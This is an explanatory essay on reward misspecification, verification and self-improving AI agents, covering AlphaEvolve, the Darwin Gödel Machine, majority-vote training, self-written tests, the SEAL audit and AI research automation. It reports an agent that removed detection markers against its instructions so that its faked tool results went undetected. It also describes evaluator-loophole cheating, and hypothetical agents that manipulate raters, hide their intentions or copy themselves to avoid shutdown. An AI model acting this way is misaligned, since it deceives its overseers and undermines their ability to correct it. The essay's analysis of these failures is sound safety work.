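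The user would probably notice and complain, and the system would then reduce the weight on steps. If it gave more weight to heart rate instead, the agent might serve the user very strong coffee. Each correction rules out one bad strategy, but the agent can then find another. Reward functions often mix ends with means, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes as a more general source of such errors. For example, steps matter to the user only as a way to get fit.

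Silver replies that feedback would correct the reward in time. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, he discusses the thought experiment about a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. If the system's overall goal were human well-being, he says, it would detect people's distress as soon as there were too many paperclips and change its combination of signals. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains.

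Byrnes answers that the feedback is also a measurement, which a capable agent could manipulate by threatening people until they gave good ratings, or by changing them so that they showed fewer signs of distress. He imagines a system that can adjust the weights on 100 signals and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever way of choosing between them won't help.

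He also expects trial and error to stop working as a way of fixing agents. An agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off as an obstacle to its plan, and might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

The agent's goals could also differ from the reward. Many agents judge a plan using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. The actual reward can correct this estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding.

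The strongest answer to Byrnes combines Silver's point about feedback with two limits on Byrnes's argument. People would start correcting an agent long before it could deceive or overpower them, so it might have learned to behave acceptably by then. The agent also need not become a planner that pursues its reward, as Turner argues about policies trained by reinforcement. Finally, Byrnes's argument is about agents that learn mainly from reward. He accepts that a language model's apparent kindness is some evidence of real kindness, because its behaviour comes largely from imitating human writing, but he expects this evidence to weaken as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training.

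Engineers could also make the agent myopic, for instance by training it only for results over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might help but thinks it would sacrifice the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

Much depends on whether serious faults show up while people can still correct them. Silver and Sutton's scheme seems well suited to faults that users can notice and undo, such as a bad exercise plan. It offers little protection when the agent can control the feedback or when one mistake does permanent damage. Byrnes's claim that every combination of signals is dangerous is a prediction about very capable agents, so it doesn't show that a modest fitness assistant would be dangerous. However, Silver and Sutton's list of signals includes likes, which are a form of engagement, and ranking by engagement has already caused trouble in Twitter's feed, a much simpler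 system.

### When is checking easier than doing?

More general models could make better judges as well as better agents, and judging a result is often easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easy. Byrnes similarly points out, in the discussion below his essay, that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one, and whether an app works without knowing how to program.

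Byrnes imagines giving someone a button that rewards an agent and telling them to press it only when they are sure they won't regret it. If the agent's task is to earn a billion dollars, that person can look at the bank account, wait and investigate before pressing. No one has to supervise the work itself. He expects this to be profitable until the agent becomes capable enough to seize the button.

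Such rewards would be very rare, and current agents usually need many. One of the faster robot systems needed about 200 attempts. If each attempt lasted a year, that many in a row would take two centuries. Byrnes regards learning from rare rewards as a capability problem that researchers will have to solve anyway to build general intelligence.

Checking is easier than doing only if the judge can see the evidence that matters, soon enough, and the agent can't fake it. Some tasks meet these conditions much better than others:

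| Task | Is checking easier? |
|---|---|
| Factoring a number | Yes. Multiplication settles it. |
| Proving a formal theorem | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem correctly. |
| Making an app | Partly. Using it shows whether it works, but not whether it has a hidden security flaw. |
| Earning money | The amount is easy to check. Whether the agent earned it honestly may not be. |
| Drawing an original picture | Often not. Copying takes one source, and ruling out copying takes a search through all of them. |
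| Improving a child's adult earnings | The result is easy to measure but arrives decades late. |
| Choosing the best treatment for a patient | No. Nobody can see how that patient would have done on another treatment. |

Research falls between these cases because an experiment can settle some scientific claims, but others depend on long arguments. Byrnes thinks a reward button would fail for alignment research because the agent would learn to produce arguments that convince people, and he takes the field's long-running disagreements as evidence that wrong arguments can be convincing. A commenter replies that in many fields recognising a good solution is still much easier than finding one. Both could be right about different parts of research. People can often check an agent's code by running it, but they can't test a claim about the behaviour of much more powerful agents until such agents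 exist.

A better grader may not be enough if the agent improves too. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 strategies and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of them, which is ten strategies. If a later grader wrongly accepts only 0.1%, but the later agent tries 10,000 strategies, the grader still wrongly accepts ten. The rubric experiments showed that a stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but they did not show what happens when the grader and the agent improve together.

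The commenter also hopes that commercial pressure will solve part of the problem. AI systems that do research will be of little use for building better AI if their papers look good but are wrong and their code passes tests but doesn't work. Companies would then have to fix reward hacking before their systems became extremely capable, and the same methods might help with alignment. Byrnes thinks companies can fix most faults that users notice, since those faults cost money, while leaving the more dangerous ones in place. He suggested that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model was a minor training problem that companies would soon correct without new ideas.

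METR still found cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol over a year later, so the problem has lasted longer than he expected. But Sol was among the most capable models, so companies can evidently make considerable progress without first solving reward hacking. Neither observation rules out the commenter's prediction, which concerns much more capable systems.

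## Can a self-improving agent measure its own improvement?

An AI system that can write software and do research can also work on itself. It might rewrite its own code, revise its instructions or train its own neural network to do better on later tasks. Most systems of this kind repeat a loop in which a language model proposes a change, a test scores the changed version, and the system keeps the change if the score rises.

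Inside a self-improvement loop, improvement means only a higher score. Zhang and colleagues, who built Veritas, point out that existing loops evaluate results with a program that existed before the loop started. If that program has a flaw, each round can build on it, so Dewey's warning that rewards matter more as agents become more autonomous applies strongly here.

Even a sound test can exaggerate progress. Suppose an agent solves 30% of programming tasks and tries 80 changes to its code, none of which makes any difference. If it tests each version on 60 tasks, the scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the best of the 80 will typically score about 44%, an apparent gain of 14 points. The same version would score about 30% on a second test with new tasks.

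### Searching for better mathematics

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system of the same name that searches for better programs by combining language models with automated evaluators. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores every candidate. The language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best of these are the starting points for the next round.

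Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Many involved finding a mathematical object that makes some quantity as large or small as possible, such as the densest way to pack shapes into a space. In the usual set-up, each program AlphaEvolve wrote had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a better object than the best so far. The program received the score of the best object it found.

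Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that, of 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. Gómez-Serrano said an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, while his team needed a day or two.

The results depended heavily on the evaluator. For a problem about cylinders that touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders, but they had more success with a score based on distances, which can also reward moving cylinders closer together. On other problems, the search drifted towards trivial solutions until they designed an evaluator that avoided these solutions.

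They also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only some points when a condition had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) equals zero at all eleven points, so it passes, but it is negative everywhere in between. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes another trick, in which a program gets a high score by returning a type of data the evaluator doesn't expect.

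Such loopholes can waste a search, but mathematicians can examine the final object without relying on the evaluator. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets that contain a line in every direction. Another AI system, Deep Think, worked out formulas for the sizes of the sets, and the researchers compared these with the actual sizes in several cases. A third system, AlphaProof, produced a formal proof in Lean for one construction. The four-dimensional argument was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

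Besides the evaluator, people supplied expertise and hints. AlphaEvolve did much better when its user was an expert in the problem. In one case, it found a much better construction after the researchers told it only that a construction of that size was possible.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms the system optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. This is the company's own account, but an algorithm's running time and use of computing power are fairly easy to measure.

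### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied a similar loop to a coding agent's own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark instead.

It starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when its score is lower than its parent's, because a later change may build on it. After 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, which took about two weeks, the best agent could edit files more precisely,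 make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. The language model that powered the agents stayed the same.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same language model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after a search on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
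| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Polyglot is a second coding benchmark, with tasks in several programming languages. Most of the gains carried over to a different language model or benchmark, so the agent had learned more than how to pass one set of tests. The gain in the last row is small enough that chance could explain it.

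During the search on Polyglot, the score on the 50 tasks used to compare agents rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agent that scored 38.0% scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores probably explains part of this difference.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks will also be better at improving itself. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which supports the assumption. But the agent could change only its own code, not the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

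In a separate experiment, an agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. The language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when none had run. The researchers wanted the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. Their software added markers to the log whenever a tool ran, and a detector searched for those markers in the model's own text, which would mean the model was imitating a tool. Agents were scored from 0 to 2, with higher scores for using real tools and not imitating them.

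One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. With no markers to copy, the model could keep inventing results undetected. The second agent could not see the detector's code, though such hacking was more common when agents could. Judged by score alone, it would have looked like the better agent. The researchers discovered that it had removed the markers by examining the change to its code.

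### Rewards from agreement

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both get their scores from programs they did not write. Without a checker or a list of correct answers, a language model can instead reward itself by majority vote. It answers the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest.

This can work because wrong answers are often scattered, while correct ones agree. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose 35% of its answers to a question are right, 45% share one error and the other 20% are various wrong answers. The shared error wins the vote and earns the reward. If each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the shares change like this:

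| Rounds of training | Shared error | Right answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% | 3% |

The average reward equals the share of answers that agree with the majority, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 35% to 5%.

This kind of training can still help overall. Suppose 30 out of 100 questions are like the one above. On the other 70, the shares are reversed, so 45% of the answers are right and 35% give the same wrong answer. Four rounds would raise average accuracy from 42% to about 66%. The model would become much better on the 70 questions and much worse on the 30, and its rewards wouldn't show which group a question was in.

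*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that training on majority votes at first improved models on mathematical problems about as much as training on known answers. With longer training, performance collapsed as the models learned to give the same answer regardless of the question, which produces perfect agreement. Testing the models on a small set of questions with known answers would reveal such a collapse even though the agreement score would not.

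In experiments by Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, robots that practised on their own avoided part of this problem because the component that computed their reward stayed fixed, whereas with majority voting the standard changes whenever the model does.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) studies agents that write their own tests. A language model had ten rounds to improve a program that played an Atari video game. In each round, it could edit both the program and the tests that graded it. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under conditions the model never saw, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

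Across seven models and five games, the final program always scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but in 15 of the 35 combinations it played worse than random. On Pong, six of the seven programs lost by the maximum margin of 21 points, though they scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on their own tests.

Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one and then lost it. In one run on the game Breakout, the actual score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the agent got nearly full marks on its own tests throughout.

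Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to overwrite useful strategies, while stronger ones are more stable but still misjudge how well their programs will perform. The misjudgment is clear in the results for GPT-5.5, which gave itself a perfect score on all five games but scored zero on Seaquest and lost Pong by the maximum margin. The evidence for greater stability is mixed. In a smaller comparison on Breakout, GPT-5.5's program peaked at about 17 and finished at 7.5, a larger drop than two of the three other models had.

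The hidden conditions also make it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from agents grading themselves. A person who didn't know that the game would repeat actions might also have written unsuitable tests. Still, a program that does worse than random play shouldn't pass a useful test.

Guo and colleagues use a general result to explain why stricter self-testing may not be enough. Let α be the probability of rejecting a harmless change and β the probability of accepting a harmful one. For any rule that uses only the evidence available to the agent,

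α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how different that evidence looks for harmless and harmful changes. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if harmless and harmful changes never produce the same evidence. If TV is 0.2, a rule that accepts only 20% of harmful changes must reject at least 60% of harmless ones. The agent needs different evidence to get past this limit. Thinking harder about the same evidence won't help, just as Everitt and colleagues' robot couldn't learn from more experience whether its readings were reversed.

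The proposed safeguard, called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), adds a fixed test that the agent can't see or change. Let b be the current program's score on this audit and c the score of the proposed replacement. SEAL accepts the replacement if

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ and ρ set how much of a drop to tolerate. If the replacement fails, the system restores both the old program and its tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change, because a numerical score could become a new target.

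The table shows actual Breakout scores, averaged over three runs. For reference, a human scores 30.5 and random play scores 1.7. In the third column, the agent could make its own tests stricter but not weaker.

| Model | No protection | Own tests could only get stricter | SEAL | SEAL, with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
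| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with SEAL than without protection, but the runs varied widely, and the methods didn't all get the same number of proposed changes. In a smaller test where they did, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A third method, which used the agent's own tests to accept or reject changes and restored the old version after a rejection, reached 13.9. It had about four fifths of SEAL's gain without an outside audit, though the audit may matter more when the agent's own tests are worse.

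The audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the actual score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, which prevented further damage but left the program below its earlier best.

Small permitted losses could also add up, because SEAL compares each proposal with the current program, not the best one so far. If ρ were 5% and every replacement scored 5% lower than the last, the audit score would fall by about 40% over ten rounds without a single rejection. Also comparing each proposal with the original program would catch this.

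### Improving the verifier along with the agent

A fixed audit suits a game with a score, but is harder to build for tasks such as writing a story. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) lets the verifier change too, but only if it passes tests of its own.

The Unified Co-Evolution method leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model drafts an answer, and a verifier program identifies one weakness. The model then makes one revision, which replaces the draft only if the verifier scores it higher by more than a set margin. The system can turn a successful revision into a general procedure and store it for later tasks.

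To choose a verifier, the system takes an answer and makes a copy with one deliberate fault, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. A good verifier should prefer the original. The system chooses the candidate that does best on its weakest type of fault, measured by what the researchers call driving capacity:

driving capacity = ¼ × (2p − 1)

where p is how often the verifier picks the original on that type of fault. Suppose one verifier is right 95%, 95% and 55% of the time on three types, and another is right 80%, 78% and 75% of the time. The first has the higher average, but its driving capacity is only 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the second. The system would choose the second, because an agent could exploit the first one's weak spot.

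At scheduled points, the system proposes new verifiers based on the tasks it has completed. A new verifier must do better on the type that the current one handles worst, win more comparisons than it loses on a separate set of examples, and not do much worse on any type.

A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged the final answers on six sets of open-ended tasks. It compared each answer with one the tested model gave without feedback or revision, so a score of 50% means no difference. Unified Co-Evolution averaged 59.0% with a small model and 57.2% with a larger one. Four other ways of giving feedback averaged 45% to 49% with the small model, so revising an answer in response to poor feedback can make it worse.

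Xu and colleagues withheld the final judge's verdicts from the agent, so it couldn't train on them. But the models that wrote the answers, the model behind the verifier and the final judge all belong to the Qwen family and may share preferences. For the larger model, the system also derived some of its criteria by comparing the model's answers with those of Qwen3.5-397B, which later served as the judge. The judge may therefore have favoured answers that had become more like its own. That comparison can't explain the smaller model's result, because the system compared the smaller model's answers with those of a different model.

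The gains were smaller on tests with objective scoring. On three sets of tasks with checkable answers or instructions, the small model's average rose from 36.1% to 38.5%, with no change on the programming tasks. On 75 spreadsheet tasks, a coding agent solved 17 with the method and 13 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Much of the benefit came from correcting the current answer, and much less from lasting changes to the agent. On one benchmark, the full method scored 58.3%. It scored 56.6% with a fixed verifier and 56.7% without stored procedures. When the system only stored procedures and didn't revise the current answer, it scored 50.8%, barely above its score with no self-improvement. The results are good evidence that careful revision helps, but weaker evidence that an agent and its verifier can keep improving each other.

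The system also depends on the verifier's accuracy. After one wrong verdict, it can replace a good answer with a worse one and store the mistake as a procedure for later tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest independent checks or a way to undo such changes.

### How much AI research can AI do?

AI companies use agents to help build their next models, a larger and less tidy form of self-improvement. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

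A constant bias in Claude's favour can't explain this rise. If the rating method stayed the same, the February figure means that the raters wrongly credited Claude with leading less than 1% of the work at that time. But a growing bias could explain some of the rise, because the raters have more chances to mistake a large contribution for leadership as Claude takes part in more projects. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings. Even an accurate index would measure only how much work Claude leads, not whether the work is good or speeds up progress.

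Kirgis and colleagues (2026) relied on outside judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

The original authors knew the problems well, and the agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. This makes the study a better test of research quality than the index. But it covers only two papers, which is too few to establish a general success rate. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail on both about 5% of the time. The original authors may also have preferred approaches like their own.

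The two findings are compatible, because Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, including many well-defined experiments, and still do poorly when it has to work from an open-ended question to a convincing result.

In a larger-scale study of software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). An agent or company that measured its improvement by the amount of code it wrote would greatly overestimate the increase in its software releases.

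One possible reason is that coding is only part of producing software. If coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which would allow 30% more releases. The two figures are therefore compatible, but this doesn't show that the other stages caused the gap. AI might also have led people to write more code for each release, or to start more projects that they never finished.

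Releases and downloads are also limited measures. A release can be a major new program or a minor correction, and downloads depend on how many people need the software and hear about it. A tool that saves a few specialists a lot of work might have very few downloads.
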